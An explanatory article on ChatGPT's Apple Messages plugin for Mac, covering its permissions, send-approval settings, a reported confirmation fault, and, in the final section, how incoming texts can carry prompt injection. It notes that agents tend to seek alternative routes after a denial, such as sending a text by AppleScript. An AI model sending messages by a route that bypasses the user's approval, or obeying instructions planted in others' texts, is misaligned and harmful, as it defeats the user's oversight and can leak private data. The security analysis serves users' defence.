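# The Apple Messages plugin in ChatGPT for Mac

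## What did OpenAI release in August 2026?

The Apple Messages plugin connects ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, to Messages, Apple's texting app. It works only on Macs. A user can ask ChatGPT what a friend wrote last month, and have it draft a reply and send it in the user's name.

OpenAI released the Apple Messages plugin on 20 August 2026. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists it as one of five items for that day, alongside a note on web addresses and the arrival of an activity-recording feature in Europe. OpenAI also wrote on X that "everyday conversations just got easier," in a post that the technology site Thurrott reproduced.

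### What the plugin does

According to OpenAI's release notes, the plugin can read and search conversations, and prepare and send messages. By default, the user has to approve the wording and recipients before the plugin sends a message.

Most press accounts also list summarising, which the language model does once the plugin has fetched the text, much as it would with text the user had pasted in. Fortune (2026), relaying OpenAI's account, gives the example of a user asking for a summary of the messages from one contact, for which ChatGPT reads that thread. A request can also cover many threads. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that ChatGPT can go through the archive and describe whom a person talks to and about what. The Next Web treats this as a different capability from writing a text, and a more revealing one. The distinction is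 fair, since describing someone's contacts draws on the whole history, while drafting a reply may need only the last few messages of one conversation.

Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* describes OpenAI's own, more modest demonstration, in which the user asked for conversations missed the day before, then had ChatGPT write and send a reply. A screenshot in iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI ChatGPT Adds Apple Messages Plugin for Mac Users* shows the last step as a box containing a drafted message about 6pm on 13 September, a question asking whether to send it to a chat named "Book Club", and a button to continue.

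OpenAI also suggested four requests for new users to try, which MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* lists:

- check the user's calendar and reply to a named person with a few free times for dinner next week;
- suggest follow-ups from yesterday's messages;
- find birthdays in the messages and add them to the calendar;
- "Find potential spam messages I can delete".

The dinner and birthday requests also need a separate calendar connection, because the plugin's functions cover only Messages. ChatGPT already had a Google Calendar plugin in August, but OpenAI did not add dedicated plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar until 27 October, according to MacRumors.

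The "I" in the spam request is the user, so ChatGPT finds messages that could be deleted and the user deletes them. iPhone in Canada read the request the same way. Some outlets took it to mean that the plugin can delete messages, which OpenAI's wording does not support. Neither the release notes nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the separate log for company customers, lists deletion as a function. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) and KNTS's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*, which both draw on OpenAI's guide to the plugin, do not mention a delete function either.

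The list doesn't mention deleting texts, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT can't do it. ChatGPT also has a more general tool, Computer Use, which lets the model click and type in other apps, and deleting a text in Messages takes only a few clicks. OpenAI has advertised help with finding spam, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT would delete a text if a user told it to.

### Chat, Work and Codex

The plugin does not work in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which is the limit new users are most likely to run into. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes the desktop app's three modes. Chat is the familiar one, for quick questions and conversation. Work is an agent, which means it carries out a task in a series of steps, using tools such as a browser, files or other apps, until it has a finished result. Codex is an agent for software development that writes and tests code and runs commands.

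OpenAI launched Work on 9 July 2026, weeks before the plugin appeared, together with a new desktop app that put all three modes in one place. A week later it added a switcher. Users now pick ChatGPT or Codex from a menu and, within ChatGPT, use a toggle to choose Chat or Work. Users who install the plugin can't use it to ask about their texts while the toggle is set to Chat.

The plugin probably works in Work and Codex because the model can already act on the user's computer in those modes. In the desktop app, Work can use local files and other programs if the user permits it, and Codex, a programming tool, can use local folders and the command line. On the web or on a phone, Work runs on OpenAI's servers and, according to OpenAI, cannot directly reach files on the user's computer. It therefore has no direct way to search the texts, which are on the Mac.

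### What OpenAI means by a plugin

OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* distinguishes between apps and plugins. An app connects ChatGPT to an outside service, such as Slack or Google Drive. A plugin is a package for a kind of task. It can include one or more apps, "skills" (written instructions that guide the model through a piece of work), templates for administrators, and extensions that add forms or interactive views. Some plugins contain only skills and don't connect to any outside service.

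Until the summer of 2026, ChatGPT had an App Directory and Codex had a separate plugin directory. OpenAI added 66 single-app plugins to the Codex directory at once in June, according to its record for business customers. On 9 July, the day it launched Work, OpenAI replaced the App Directory with a Plugin Directory that covers ChatGPT on the web and on the desktop, including Work and Codex. Existing connections continued to work as before.

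Apple Messages joined that directory six weeks later. iClarified mentions an earlier OpenAI link to Apple Music for finding and saving songs. Unlike most plugins in the directory, which connect to an online account when the user signs in, the Messages plugin connects to a program on the same computer, and setting it up mainly involves granting permissions in macOS.

Users choose whether to install the plugin. They open Plugins in the desktop app, find Apple Messages under Public (the heading for plugins that anyone may install) and install it. They then start a new conversation in Work or Codex and type a request. They can name the plugin with an @ sign, as in OpenAI's birthday example, but they don't have to, because OpenAI says ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request. The company told Fortune that ChatGPT reads Messages only after a request that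 specifically requires information from them. Together, these statements mean that a general question, such as one about weekend plans, may lead ChatGPT to search a user's texts even if the user didn't mention them.

### iMessage, SMS and RCS

A conversation in the Messages app can travel in three ways, and the plugin reads all of them.

iMessage is Apple's own service. It carries messages over the internet between Apple devices. SMS, short for Short Message Service, is the old standard of the mobile networks and works on practically any phone. RCS, or Rich Communication Services, is its modern successor, with better pictures, group chats and signs that the other person is typing. When an iPhone owner texts someone who has an Android phone, the message goes by RCS or SMS. A Mac has no mobile line of its own, so texts of these two kinds reach it by way of the user's iPhone.

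The three also differ in how private messages are in transit. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read it. Proton, a company that sells privacy products, points out in its analysis of the plugin that iMessage has this protection between Apple devices. SMS has no end-to-end encryption, so a mobile operator can read the messages it carries. Whether an RCS conversation is end-to-end encrypted depends on the phones and networks at both ends.

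These differences hardly affect the plugin. End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit, and the devices at each end decrypt it so that people can read it. The plugin works on one of those devices, the user's Mac, so it can read an iMessage as easily as an SMS without breaking Apple's encryption.

### Who can use it, and where

KNTS and iClarified both report that the plugin is available on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, although OpenAI requires a paid plan for Work on the web and on phones. Using Work counts against the same kind of allowance as using Codex, so how much a person can do with the plugin will still depend on their plan.

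OpenAI includes the Messages plugin only in the version of the ChatGPT app for Macs with Apple silicon, according to iClarified, which cites the plugin guide. Apple silicon refers to the processors that Apple designs itself, starting with the M1. Older Macs have Intel processors. The app itself runs on both kinds of Mac if they have macOS 14 or later, according to OpenAI's *What are the system requirements for the ChatGPT macOS app?* Some early reports were unclear about the plugin's hardware requirement, and Thurrott was too broad in writing that all users of ChatGPT for Mac could have it. The older Mac app, which OpenAI has renamed ChatGPT Classic and still supports, can't use the plugin because it lacks Work and Codex.

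| Where | Does the plugin work? |
|---|---|
| Work or Codex in the new desktop app, on a Mac with Apple silicon | Yes, on every plan |
| Chat in the same app | No |
| The desktop app on an Intel Mac | No |
| ChatGPT Classic | No |
| ChatGPT on the web or in the phone app | No |
| Codex on the command line | No, since the plugin is part of the desktop app |
| Texting ChatGPT from Messages | No |

The plugin lets ChatGPT use Messages. Its name might suggest that people can text ChatGPT as a contact, but they cannot. OpenAI does offer that on WhatsApp, where people in the European Economic Area have again been able to message ChatGPT at an OpenAI phone number since July 2026. The Messages plugin has no such number, and a user away from the Mac cannot text it an instruction.

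Codex users may have a way around this. Codex Remote lets them start or continue a task on their Mac, and approve its actions, from the ChatGPT phone app. Because the task runs on the Mac, it might be able to use the plugin. OpenAI doesn't mention using the two together in its release notes, so users can't rely on it working.

In all of OpenAI's examples for the Messages plugin, a person at the Mac asks for something before the plugin acts. Work can start a task by itself when something happens in a connected service, but OpenAI does not list incoming texts among the events that can do this. The events it names are new Gmail messages, new Slack messages and activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

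In company-managed workspaces, administrators can turn the plugin off for their staff using the existing Computer Use control, according to OpenAI's business release notes.

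## How does the plugin read and send messages on a Mac?

According to OpenAI, the plugin uses tools that macOS already has. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's explanation that Apple did not build a new iMessage application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others, for ChatGPT. The technology site tbreak reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg the plugin instead uses AppleScript, Apple's language for telling one Mac app to do something on behalf of another, and Accessibility, which lets one app operate another's windows and buttons. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that the plugin runs locally on the Mac and does not create an index of all messages, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Mac App Can Now Control iMessage, Which Apple Probably Won’t Like*.

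Those statements don't explain how the plugin finds an old message. Other Mac programs that read and send texts have public documentation, and they all work in much the same way. They open the file where Messages keeps its history and send new texts through AppleScript. OpenAI's plugin asks for the same permissions, so it very probably does the same.

### The message history is a file on the Mac

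Messages keeps its history in chat.db, a database file in the user's Library folder. The file uses SQLite, a common format that many programs can search. The command-line tool macos-messages, which is for reading one's own texts, opens the file directly to look up conversations.

macOS guards this file more strictly than an ordinary document. A program that a user runs can normally open that user's files. For chat.db, a part of macOS called Transparency, Consent, and Control also checks whether the user has given the program Full Disk Access. Without it, according to AiMessage's *Permissions*, the setup guide for another messaging tool, any attempt to open the file fails, whatever the file's ordinary permissions are.

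Codex users can read their texts this way without OpenAI's plugin. Ecosyste.ms' *imessage-tools* describes an independent add-on for Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code that reads chat.db after the user gives Full Disk Access to the terminal, the window for typing commands. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes an iMessage extension that also uses macOS automation and permission prompts.

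OpenAI says it builds no index, which fits this design because a program can search chat.db afresh for each request. The design also means that the plugin can find only what is on that Mac. If someone has never used Messages there, the file may not exist, which would explain why KNTS lists setting up Messages as a requirement.

### What each permission opens

Accounts of the setup differ slightly. MacRumors and Engadget mention Full Disk Access, contact names and automation tools, while Sataua lists Full Disk Access, AppleScript and Accessibility. If AppleScript counts as automation, there are four kinds of access in total.

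Full Disk Access lets ChatGPT search old messages, and it is also the broadest permission involved. macOS can't limit it to Messages. Proton points out that it also gives ChatGPT access to Mail, Safari history, local backups and some administrative settings. A later update could start reading those without a new permission prompt. Proton sells a competing AI assistant and has an interest in making the plugin look risky, but it describes the permission correctly. Users therefore have to rely on OpenAI, rather than macOS, to keep ChatGPT to Messages, though none of this is evidence that it reads anyone's email through the plugin.

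The permission also belongs to an app, not a plugin. The setup instructions for macos-messages, for example, have the user give Full Disk Access to the terminal, or to a code editor if the tool runs inside one. Other commands the user runs in that terminal then have the same access. ChatGPT may work similarly, because Codex can run commands within the desktop app. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a sandbox, which restricts the files the agent can reach, and approval settings, which determine when it must ask before running a command. Those restrictions may keep a Codex task from accessing Mail even when macOS would allow it, but they are part of OpenAI's software, and users can loosen them.

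Full Disk Access does not limit an app to reading files. macos-messages opens the database in read-only mode because its developer chose to, but OpenAI has not said whether its plugin does the same.

Contacts access lets the plugin match names to the phone numbers and other details that identify people in the message database. Without it, a search for "Anna" may find only messages that contain the word and miss the ones she wrote. The permission also exposes the rest of the address book. Refusing it would not necessarily protect those entries, because Full Disk Access also unlocks the Contacts database. macos-messages, for example, gets names by opening that database and needs no further permission.

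Automation lets ChatGPT give commands to Messages through AppleScript, such as an instruction to send a certain text to a certain chat. AiMessage uses it for this purpose. It is the narrowest of the four permissions because macOS asks about each target app separately, so letting ChatGPT control Messages does not let it control Mail. However, macOS does not check the wording or recipient of a text, so ChatGPT has to ask the user to approve each one.

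The plugin also uses the Mac's Accessibility features, which let one app read what is in another's windows and press its buttons. Apple made them largely for screen readers and other aids for disabled people. OpenAI has confirmed that the plugin uses them but has not said for which steps. One likely reason is that AppleScript can do only what an app's developer has provided for. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes how Perplexity's assistant found an album in Apple's Music app but could not start it through AppleScript, while Codex opened the album and pressed play. The plugin may use Accessibility to fill similar gaps in Messages.

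Accessibility can also extend beyond Messages to the windows of almost any app. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* says that an app with both Accessibility and Screen Recording, which lets it see the screen, can in principle do anything on the computer. None of the reports lists Screen Recording as a requirement for the Messages plugin, but people who already use ChatGPT to operate other apps will have granted it.

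### Installing the plugin

Setup takes a few minutes and goes through both ChatGPT and macOS:

1. The user installs Apple Messages from the plugin directory.
2. ChatGPT shows a permissions screen, which states that the app will access the message history stored on the Mac, according to Outlook Business.
3. In System Settings, under Privacy & Security, the user turns on Full Disk Access for ChatGPT.
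4. The user allows access to contact names, automation and Accessibility when asked.
5. In Work, the user keeps the "Work locally" option selected, which OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* advises for any task that needs apps or files on the computer.

If ChatGPT still can't find any messages, the user should quit the app completely and reopen it. According to the instructions for macos-messages, Full Disk Access takes effect only after the program that received it restarts, and the same is probably true of ChatGPT.

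A person has to do all of the plugin's setup. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to the feature that lets Codex operate other apps, says the feature cannot approve macOS security and privacy prompts or sign in as an administrator, so ChatGPT should not be able to complete the setup by itself.

### One request from start to finish

Before making a request such as "Check my calendar and reply to Anna with times I'm free for dinner," a user who keeps appointments in Apple's calendar has to connect the iCloud Calendar plugin. According to MacStories, that plugin needs an app-specific password, a separate password that Apple issues for a single outside program.

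ChatGPT then works in a loop, which the Codex Manual describes for Codex. The app calls the model, carries out the action indicated by the model's output, and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input. The app repeats these steps until the task is complete. OpenAI has not published the exact order, but Work probably handles the dinner request in the same way, roughly as follows.

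| Step | What happens on the Mac or in the connected account | Permission used | What the model receives | Does ChatGPT ask the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the task | The app passes on the request | None | The request and a description of the tools it can use | No |
| Check the calendar | The calendar plugin looks up events | The calendar account's sign-in | Dates and times, probably with event titles | Depends on the calendar plugin's settings |
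| Find Anna | The Messages plugin matches her name to a number and a chat | Contacts access, or Full Disk Access | The matching person or chat | Perhaps, if there are several Annas |
| Read the conversation | The plugin looks up recent messages in the history | Full Disk Access | The text of those messages | No |
| Write the reply | Nothing | None | Nothing new | No |
| Request approval | The app shows the draft and its recipient | None | The user's decision | Yes, by default |
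| Send | Messages sends the text | Automation, possibly with Accessibility | Confirmation or an error | No |

The calendar lookup uses none of the Mac permissions, because that plugin connects to an online account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that separate settings control when ChatGPT may read from or make changes to such an account. A user could therefore see one permission request for the calendar and another for the text to Anna.

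ChatGPT can write a better reply if it reads Anna's earlier messages, because she may have mentioned being away on Thursday, which the calendar would not show. It is not clear how much of the conversation ChatGPT reads. A few recent messages would usually be enough, but a search for her last mention of dinner could go back years.

OpenAI says the plugin "runs locally", and it does look up messages on the Mac, but the model that writes the reply runs on OpenAI's servers, so the text it uses has to leave the computer. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, also says that OpenAI processes a user's conversation with ChatGPT. The Next Web complained that the release notes do not specify which parts of a conversation are sent for processing. In the dinner example, the parts sent would have to include whatever the model needs from Anna's texts and the user's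 calendar.

Once the user approves the draft, Messages sends it the same way it sends a text typed by hand. The plugin can also send files, according to Cult of Mac's *ChatGPT can now handle your iMessages, SMS and RCS texts*, so a user could ask it to attach a restaurant's menu.

### Why not let ChatGPT click through Messages?

ChatGPT could in principle do much of this with Computer Use, OpenAI's tool for operating apps through screenshots and simulated clicks. MacStories found that the tool relies mainly on the accessibility tree, a structured description of everything in a window that macOS provides for screen readers. The model can read labels and text directly from the tree, and uses screenshots when it has to.

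Computer Use would still have to work through Messages much as a person does. To find a restaurant that Anna recommended last winter, it would open the app, type into the search field, choose a result, read the window and perhaps scroll for more. It would have to check the screen after each action. MacStories also found that the tree can contain a lot of text, with the useful part sometimes 20 levels deep, and that Computer Use was slower than a skilled person who knew the app.

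A database search skips nearly all of this. It can go through years of messages at once and return only the matches, each with its sender and date. It also doesn't depend on where Apple puts the search field, so a redesign of the Messages window is less likely to break it. Sending by AppleScript has a similar advantage because the command names the chat, so the plugin doesn't have to find and click on it. OpenAI recommends a dedicated plugin over Computer Use for getting data and for repeated operations. The plugin should therefore be faster and more reliable, though this is inferred from its design rather than measured. Where it uses Accessibility to operate the Messages window, it may still have some of the same problems as Computer Use.

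The Messages plugin appears to share some of its underlying software with Computer use. iClarified reports that the plugin's settings are on the Computer use page of the ChatGPT app, which fits with the control that administrators use to turn the plugin off.

Computer Use has an advantage for cautious users because OpenAI's instructions do not call for Full Disk Access. It needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, and asks before it uses each app. Someone who wants help with a single conversation might prefer to let ChatGPT see that window without giving it access to the rest of the message history. They would lose the fast search and still be granting two powerful permissions. Copying the few relevant messages into an ordinary chat would be simpler still.

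### Turning the access off

Users can withdraw the permissions in System Settings, under Privacy & Security, by switching ChatGPT off in the lists for Full Disk Access, Contacts, Automation and Accessibility. The entry may have a slightly different name because the Messages plugin may run as a separate program. MacStories found that Computer Use runs this way, as a small program inside Codex's files. Quitting and reopening ChatGPT after changing the permissions is sensible.

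Turning off Full Disk Access matters most, because it stops ChatGPT from reading the message history, Mail, Safari history and the other protected files. ChatGPT might still be able to send a text, since sending uses Automation. Turning off Automation for Messages should block sending through AppleScript, but ChatGPT could still press the send button if it has Accessibility permission. Turning off Accessibility would also stop Computer Use from working in other apps. Turning off Contacts alone achieves little while Full Disk Access is on.

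Proton recommends turning off Full Disk Access whenever the plugin is not in use. This is good advice for someone who searches old texts once a month. Someone who uses it every day would have to change the setting and probably restart ChatGPT each time, and few people are likely to keep doing that.

macOS gives these permissions to the ChatGPT app, so they will almost certainly stay on after the user removes the plugin, until the user switches them off. Messages that ChatGPT has already read also remain in the conversations where it used them, unless the user deletes those conversations. The user has to remove the calendar plugin separately. If it connects to iCloud, they should also revoke the app-specific password in their Apple account.

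## When does ChatGPT ask before it sends a text?

By default, ChatGPT asks before sending each text, as OpenAI's release notes state. A user can turn off that check for a particular chat. A separate setting controls how freely ChatGPT may act during a whole task, and a fault involving that setting led to reports that ChatGPT can text people without permission.

### The confirmation

When ChatGPT has a text ready, the app shows the draft and the chat it is meant for, as in the "Book Club" screenshot. According to iClarified's account of OpenAI's plugin guide, the user can then choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". "Allow once" covers only that text, so ChatGPT will ask again before sending the next one. If the user chooses "Always allow sending to this chat", later texts to that chat go out without a confirmation.

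The confirmation helps the user catch obvious mistakes, such as the wrong Anna, a group chat in place of a private one, or a tone the user would never take. It helps less with factual errors, because a reply that offers Thursday at seven looks fine even if the user's calendar shows a conflict. ChatGPT asks for confirmation after it has read whatever messages it needed for the draft, so refusing to send the text doesn't undo the reading.

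Some requests will produce several confirmations. For example, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for follow-ups to yesterday's messages. A user who sends those follow-ups to six people with "Allow once" should have to approve each one separately.

### Approving a chat in advance

Persistent approval covers one chat. If a user grants it for a conversation with Anna, ChatGPT will still ask before texting Anna's brother. It will presumably also ask before texting a group that includes Anna, because the group is a separate chat in Messages.

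Other "always allow" options in ChatGPT are broader. In Computer Use, users can approve an entire app for future tasks. For an online account connected to ChatGPT, "Always allow" can cover all later supported actions, according to OpenAI's guide to app permissions.

iClarified mentions no limit on the subject, number or timing of the texts ChatGPT can send in an approved chat. In a group chat, everyone receives every text. OpenAI has not said what happens when somebody joins the group later, but the newcomer would probably get the texts too, because the approval applies to the chat.

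MacRumors reported that OpenAI warns against granting persistent approval. iClarified described a slightly milder warning, that the option removes the final review before a text goes out and users should turn it on only when the risk is acceptable. OpenAI gives such warnings fairly often, including for the setting that lets ChatGPT take any action in a connected account and the one that lets it edit any file on the computer, although The Next Web thought it unusual for a company to caution people about a feature it had built.

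Whether the risk is acceptable depends mostly on who is in the chat. It is reasonable in a chat that someone uses only to text themselves reminders, but harder to justify in one with an employer or a client, because a text is hard to take back once the other person has read it.

The user's needs can change as well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites work by Michael and Roesner on how a permission that a user sets in advance may not fit a later context. Suppose someone approves the chat with their partner so that ChatGPT can send shopping lists. Two months later, they ask ChatGPT to reply to a message about money, expecting to check the wording first. ChatGPT could send the reply at once, because the approval wasn't limited to shopping lists.

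To withdraw persistent approval, iClarified explains, the user:

1. opens Settings in the ChatGPT app and goes to Computer use;
2. selects Manage next to Messages;
3. removes the chat from "Always allowed to send".

ChatGPT will then ask again before each text to that chat. The same settings page has a list called "Always-allowed apps" for reviewing which apps ChatGPT may operate. That list covers whole apps, so single chats don't appear in it.

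### The task permission setting

Each task in Work or Codex also has its own permission setting, in a menu below the box where the user types. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, describes three modes:

- **Ask for approval:** ChatGPT can read and edit files in its workspace, the area set aside for the task, and run routine commands. It asks the user before it goes beyond the workspace or uses the internet.
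- **Approve for me:** The workspace has the same limits, but an automatic reviewer handles requests to go beyond them. The app's settings call this mode Auto-review.
- **Full access:** ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands that use the internet, without asking.

"Ask for approval" is always available. To use either of the other modes, a person has to enable it under Settings > General > Permissions and then select it from the menu. Enabling a mode doesn't change existing chats, so installing the Messages plugin shouldn't by itself give anyone Full access.

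"Approve for me" saves the user some interruptions by letting another AI system make the decision. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* says this reviewer is supposed to block actions that might transmit personal data or weaken security, but that OpenAI admits it can make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Everyday requests about texts are often ambiguous by accident, such as "Tell them I can't make it," which leaves ChatGPT to work out who "they" are.

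OpenAI describes these modes mainly in terms of files, commands and internet access, and sending a text doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex can also ask for approval when it uses a connected app in a way that has side effects, even if it changes no file and runs no command. Texting a friend is a side effect. OpenAI has not said whether the Messages confirmation uses this mechanism or a separate one, so it remains uncertain how some combinations of the settings behave.

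| Task permission setting | Chat with per-send approval | Chat with persistent approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | ChatGPT asks the user before each text | ChatGPT sends without asking |
| Approve for me | The confirmation should appear. Whether the automatic reviewer could ever answer it is undocumented | Undocumented, but ChatGPT probably sends without asking |
| Full access | The confirmation may not appear, and the text then probably stays unsent | Undocumented, but ChatGPT probably sends without asking |

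It is unclear whether ChatGPT always asks the user before it sends a text in "Approve for me" mode. OpenAI recommends this mode to people whose confirmations fail to appear, so the confirmation should work there, and by default the user approves each text. But in its technical documentation for Codex, OpenAI also says that "eligible" approval requests go to the automatic reviewer in this mode, without specifying whether a text message is eligible. Anyone who wants to be sure of seeing every text before it is sent can choose "Ask for approval".

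Combining full access with persistent approval is best avoided. ChatGPT could then send a text to the approved chat without confirmation, and could open any file on the Mac without asking while it worked on the message.

### Can ChatGPT text people without permission?

iClarified reports that OpenAI's plugin guide lists a known issue. When a task runs with Full access, or another setting that turns off approval prompts, the plugin may not show the confirmation it needs before it can send a text. As a workaround, OpenAI suggests switching to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me". The technology site iGeeksBlog also reports that full-access tasks may not show the send confirmation. Neither site reports that the plugin sends the text anyway.

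The story changed as other outlets picked it up. The Next Web wrote that certain tasks can disable the approval prompt, and called this a failure of the safety mechanism. It didn't mention Full access, or that ChatGPT needs the confirmation in order to send. PhoneArena then reported that OpenAI had admitted that certain tasks can get around the prompt and send messages without the user's permission. PhoneArena added that it didn't know which tasks these were. The guide identifies them, so PhoneArena probably relied on someone else's summary, quite possibly one from The Next Web, which it mentions in the same article.

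The claim also appears in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* describes a security flaw that lets ChatGPT send messages without approval, and classifies it as an incident that has already caused harm. The entry does not identify any message sent this way or any recipient. The page says its contents should not be reported as the OECD's official view. AI wrote the summary and classification from press coverage, so the entry does not independently support PhoneArena's account.

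OpenAI's wording, as iClarified relays it, suggests instead that a text should stay unsent if ChatGPT needs a confirmation and the app can't display one. That would explain the workaround of switching to a mode in which the confirmation appears. OpenAI's other features also tend to stop when an approval is missing. In connected accounts, ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action instead of showing a prompt. When a new email or Slack message starts a scheduled task, any action that needs approval waits until the user has reviewed it.

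PhoneArena's reading is still understandable. Full access normally has the opposite effect. OpenAI's technical documentation pairs it with an approval policy called "never", under which Codex carries on without stopping for prompts. Someone who knew that could easily assume that texts are sent the same way. The known issue, as reported, also doesn't rule out that the text is sent. The fault most likely prevents texts from being sent, but OpenAI could clarify this with one more sentence in its guide.

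Full access carries another risk, separate from the known issue. It lets ChatGPT run commands on the Mac without asking, and a short AppleScript command can send a text. If the plugin couldn't get a confirmation, the model might try AppleScript instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a user denies them permission. Neither PhoneArena nor the OECD entry describes ChatGPT doing this with a text, but the risk is a good reason not to use Full access for a task that involves Messages.

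OpenAI's release notes list no fix between the launch and 10 September. The company may have fixed the fault later without announcing it, since the notes mostly cover new features. Users lose very little by assuming the fault is still there and keeping to "Ask for approval".

### What employers can switch off

Administrators can turn off the plugin through the Computer Use control. For large organisations, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that this control is on the Policies & Configurations page and that a policy can apply to everyone or to selected groups. A company could therefore turn the plugin off for its legal department only. If the administrator makes the restriction a requirement, employees can't relax it, and approving a prompt doesn't override it. Those employees also lose Computer Use in every other app.

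OpenAI also offers narrower controls. Administrators can allow or block individual Mac apps, and if two rules conflict, the block takes precedence. They can also stop employees from saving "Always allow" approvals for apps. But OpenAI doesn't promise that blocking Messages alone would stop the plugin, or that forbidding saved approvals would make every text need a confirmation. It describes these as controls on how ChatGPT operates apps, while the plugin can probably search the message file without operating Messages, and persistent approval applies to a chat, not to an app. An employer that needs certainty should turn off the whole feature.

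OpenAI doesn't let people in managed workspaces permanently choose "Always allow" for connected online accounts. It hasn't announced the same limit for Messages chats, although a text to the wrong client could do as much damage as an email.

These controls apply to the company's ChatGPT workspace. Because the plugin is available on free plans, an employee might still be able to install it on a work Mac with a personal account. The Next Web also notes that OpenAI has not published guidance for administrators on Macs that mix personal and professional messages. In a note on the plugin, *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, the law firm Holland & Hart tells lawyers to consider how the plugin affects confidentiality.

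### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation helps only if the user reads it, and people who see the same prompt repeatedly tend to stop reading it. Recent research on this covers AI agents in general, and much of it concerns software developers, whose agents ask permission to run commands and change files. It is still the closest available evidence on how people approve a series of texts.

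Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A user who has just approved twenty texts in a row may feel that ChatGPT has earned persistent approval, but they have little basis for thinking so if they barely read the last fifteen. The study relies on participants' accounts of their own behaviour, so it doesn't measure how many bad actions they let through.

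*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little. These add up to 111, so a few reports must belong to both groups.

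The users in these reports got into trouble more often by switching the prompts off than by misunderstanding them. This suggests that persistent approval deserves more caution than the occasional careless click. But reports of failures don't show how often a prompt prevented a failure, and people may be less willing to report that they approved something without reading it.

The Messages confirmation should work better than most of the prompts in this research. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. A command can look harmless and still run a script whose contents the user never sees. With a drafted text, the user sees the exact words the recipient will get. Most people will also send far fewer texts through ChatGPT than a developer's agent runs commands, so they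 should tire of the prompts less quickly.

But texts are short and often look alike, so a user who has approved five versions of "Sounds good, see you then" may not notice that the sixth is going to the wrong group. A text that ChatGPT wrote because of a misleading instruction in somebody else's message is also hard to spot at a glance, especially if the wording is polite and plausible.

Asking less often creates its own problems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that their reliance on user approval creates a high risk of privacy fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too many permissions. The only alternative was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. ChatGPT's "Approve for me" is this kind of alternative. "Always allow" options also reduce fatigue, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security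 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that they silently expand what the agent can do on its own.

OpenAI has limited that effect by making persistent approval apply to one chat at a time, so a user who is tired of confirmations can't turn them off for every contact with one click. Approved chats can still add up over several months, and a user who approved them in a hurry may not remember them all, so the "Always allowed to send" list is worth checking from time to time.

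## Can an incoming text mislead ChatGPT?

An incoming text can mislead ChatGPT because its model receives other people's messages as text, just as it receives the user's request, and can wrongly treat part of a message as an instruction to follow. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) defines it as an attacker trying to override ChatGPT's intended behaviour by embedding malicious instructions in content that a model is likely to process.

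### How prompt injection works

Most software keeps commands separate from data. If a friend texts "call a taxi", the Messages app displays the words but doesn't call one, because it treats texts only as data to store and display.

Language models do not firmly separate instructions from other text. When a user asks about their messages, the model receives the request, a description of the available tools and the messages the plugin found as one stream of text. Labels in that stream show where each part came from, and AI companies train their models to put the user's instructions above anything a tool returns. But because this behavior is learned, a model can get it wrong, just as it can get a fact wrong.

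Text messages make this harder because they are full of genuine instructions. People ask each other by text to bring a folder, ring the dentist or pass on a change of plan. One of OpenAI's suggested requests, for follow-ups to yesterday's messages, depends on ChatGPT identifying what other people want. The model therefore has to work out which instructions the user would want it to act on, and how far, rather than ignore them all.

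A text can also mislead ChatGPT by accident, for much the same reason that a deliberate attack can. Suppose a friend writes "Tell the others we're meeting at eight", and the user, who has already told them, asks ChatGPT to deal with anything outstanding. ChatGPT might draft a second announcement.

### Why the plugin is a risky combination

A misled model can do little harm if it has nothing private to reveal and no way to act. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make prompt injection dangerous: an AI agent can reach private data, reads content from people the user has no reason to trust, and can send information out. The Apple Messages plugin meets all three.

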